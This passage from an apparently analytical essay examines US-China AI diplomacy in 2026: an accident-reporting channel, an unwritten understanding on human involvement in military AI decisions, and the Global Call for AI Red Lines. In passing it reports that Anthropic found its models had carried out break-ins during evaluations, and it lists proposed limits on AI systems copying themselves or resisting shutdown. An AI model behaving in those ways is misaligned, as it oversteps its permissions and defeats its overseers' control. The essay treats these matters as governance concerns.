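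0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.46.

If it reports nine accidents in ten, silence raises the probability to

0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.81.

If a government reliably reports accidents through the channel, its failure to report one becomes more alarming. Reliable use of the channel could therefore make an unreported accident more dangerous, unless both sides know which accidents are too small to report. An attacker might also send a false alert, which would make genuine alerts less reassuring.

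A government can also report only what it knows. Anthropic learned of its models' break-ins only when it reviewed its own evaluations. US reporting through the channel therefore depends on the early-warning system that the Super Intelligence Force has asked Emil Michael to build.

On 10 November Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish, so it was probably not in operation then. It is unclear whether it is now.

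### What Bessent described and nobody wrote down

Bessent made these remarks in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". The published Chinese summary had listed neither subject. Bessent also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想*, relaying a CNBC report, noted that he did not commit to limiting the technology's development.

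Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Both sides promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese summary, but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal limits. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (張, 2026). The next day he announced that the two countries would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that nobody had explained what the guardrails would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them.

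Bessent gave the most specific account, in a CNBC interview on 20 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of what the leaders agreed. In the first, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the second, "no major military operation" should start without human involvement. An autonomous drone that chose and attacked a single vehicle would break the first version but probably not the second.

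"Involved" is also a weak word, because it covers an officer who approves a computer's list of targets in a few seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

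According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. Rediff (2026) quotes Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should make sure AI "remains under human control". This is compatible with Bessent's account but broader, and it does not mention military decisions.

Lack of time is a poor explanation for the missing text. At the same gathering, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a written declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). But that sentence was decades old, so agreeing on it took little work. A new sentence on military AI would have needed approval from two defence establishments, and one may have refused. Bessent may also have described a friendly exchange as something firmer than it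 was.

### Did the November exchange take place?

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, stated that the two governments had confirmed the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. UDN is the only source for that date and published its report beforehand, so it remains uncertain whether the meeting took place as planned.

The two governments also have ways to avoid admitting a failure, and if they did miss November, they lost only a little credibility. UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識* reports that Bessent and He Lifeng, who lead the dialogue, both attended the Shenzhen summit. Either government could therefore count the conversation there as the promised exchange. UDN's report on the planned meeting also described the original agreement as a promise to meet in the fourth quarter, which would give them until 31 December.

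### Why the summits did not discuss slowing down

By November, Trump and Xi had met three times in 2026, and they expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. The AI dialogue was a result of both the Beijing summit in May and the Washington summit in September, and Bessent promised that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" it. Officials who need results to announce at each meeting will prefer items they can finish in time, such as a forum, a channel or the date of the next session.

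The Washington and Shenzhen summits were only eight weeks apart. When the next summit is that close, leaders can easily postpone a hard question, and no single summit puts much pressure on them. But frequent meetings also give each side good reason to expect another round, and in the repeated game described earlier, restraint is worthwhile only if both sides expect one.

More time would probably not have produced an agreement to slow down, because neither government wanted one. Trump told CBS that he did not oppose guardrails but did not want them to leave the United States second to China, according to World Journal. Bessent said the lead held by American laboratories was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. By that reasoning, any slowdown that shortened the lead would make the United States less safe, even if the models themselves became safer.

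On 20 November Trump put it more bluntly: "Whoever wins SI wins." That comes close to caring only about the gap between the two sides, and Keohane and Stein thought a regime could not help in that case. This attitude also helps explain why the two sides could discuss reporting accidents and keeping an officer in charge of a major attack, since neither side has to give up any of its competitive position to do these things. Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

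China's reasons are less explicit. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries should each develop their strengths and not guard against each other, according to Yicai's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026). In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for globally applicable rules and for AI that benefits people and stays under human control, according to Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). In these statements China treats development as the aim and rules as a way to make it safe, but does not say how fast development should go.

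Chinese officials also had reason to be suspicious of an American request to slow down. In May, Bessent said he did not think there would be any discussions with China on AI if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing. They also expected Washington to tighten controls on Chinese AI. Someone who believes this would see a joint slowdown as another form of the chip restrictions. If each side believes the other needs the talks more, each has a reason to wait for the other to concede.

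### A date for everyone

Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations in September 2025. Red lines are things that no AI system should do or that nobody should use AI for. The call urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make sure they were "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 200 prominent people and more than 70 organisations signed it. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, several former heads of state, and a few employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

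The call left governments to choose the limits, but its organisers suggested some. Several would restrict what people do with AI, such as letting it control nuclear weapons, building lethal autonomous weapons, or using it for mass surveillance. Others would restrict what AI systems do, such as copying themselves without permission or resisting shutdown.

A ban on a particular use of AI resembles existing arms control, since a government can at least order its officials to obey it. A limit on a system's behaviour is harder to write, because no test can prove that a model will never copy itself. Governments would have to agree on which tests to run and how many failures to tolerate. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments struggled to define this kind of threshold, even though each could set its own.

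The United Nations was, in principle, the most natural place to negotiate. In August 2025, a month before the call, the General Assembly had created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's task is to summarize the evidence each year without prescribing policy. Governments can discuss that evidence in the dialogue, and the chairs of each session write a summary, not a treaty text. Both mandates exclude military uses, so red lines on nuclear or autonomous weapons would have needed another forum.

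The timetable did not fit the campaigners' deadline either. The Assembly planned the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Even if both bodies did everything the Assembly had asked, by December 2026 governments would have a scientific assessment and a record of their discussion, but no agreement on limits.

American opposition was a bigger obstacle. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States was one of only two countries to vote against. Kratsios later rejected "a globalist scheme of control" for AI, and Stan reports that the United States had also asked the G20 not to govern it. In Shenzhen, Trump repeated that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. China says it wants common rules and a central role for the United Nations, which is closer to the call but does not commit it to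 these limits or this date.

As of early December 2026, with less than four weeks left in the year, an agreement on limits that includes the United States is very unlikely by the deadline. The main remaining summit is the G20, hosted by the United States, which has asked the group to leave AI alone. Other countries could still agree on limits, but these would not bind most of the leading developers.

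The understanding Bessent described is the closest that two major powers have come to one of the suggested red lines. There is no good evidence that the campaign caused it. Presidents Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024, ten months before the call for agreed limits, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### Two partial regimes

The US-China dialogue has an unusual mix of Krasner's elements. The two governments have procedures for their talks, with named leaders, an existing framework and a date for the next session, but no specific rules. They share the principle that humans should stay in control of AI, and perhaps a norm of warning each other about accidents, but they have not agreed on what either requires. The White House commitments of 2023, by contrast, had principles and norms but hardly any procedures.

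Their procedures are also better suited to discussion than to making decisions. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Such exchanges could build some trust without requiring any decision. But the AI dialogue is part of the trade consultations, and China has threatened countermeasures against the latest chip restrictions. If the trade truce breaks down when it is up for renewal in January, the AI talks may stop too, perhaps at a time when an incident makes them most useful.

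The dialogue has not yet met the other half of the test, because neither government has given up a short-term interest for the sake of the talks. The US tightened its chip controls in the week of the Shenzhen summit, and neither government has limited what its developers may build.

The red lines call is a proposal for a regime. Its signatories share principles and norms, but governments would have to turn these into rules and procedures, and they have not converged on them. The call could still give diplomats a list to start from in a later negotiation.

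### Relying on an unwritten understanding

Krasner held that a regime's elements can be implicit, so the Shenzhen understanding might create expectations even without a written text. The American and Soviet governments avoided publicly criticizing each other over leaks from underground nuclear tests, though no treaty required this, and the test moratorium was based on separate announcements.

Under those arrangements, each side knew fairly well what the other was supposed to do and could often tell whether it had done so. A government notices when its rival criticises it in public, and can detect an atmospheric nuclear test. The content of the Shenzhen arrangement is uncertain, because Bessent gave two versions and China has confirmed only a broader principle. Compliance is even harder to determine, because after an attack a foreign government may learn which weapon struck but not whether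 an officer or a computer chose the target.

The understanding can still help the two leaders somewhat. If Xi believes that Trump means it, he may be slower to assume that a sudden American move is an automated attack. But that belief depends on two people's judgement of each other. A Chinese commander who did not attend the meeting has no text to follow, and Trump's successor could deny that there was an agreement. Other countries have even less to rely on. An American ally cannot base its own rules for autonomous weapons on a sentence from a television interview.

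Leaving the understanding unwritten avoided arguments over definitions and inspections that might have prevented it. The best sign that expectations are converging would be if China repeated Bessent's narrower formula in its own words, or if either government put it into orders for its armed forces. The leaders could also write it down in Miami, where they will already have a deadline.
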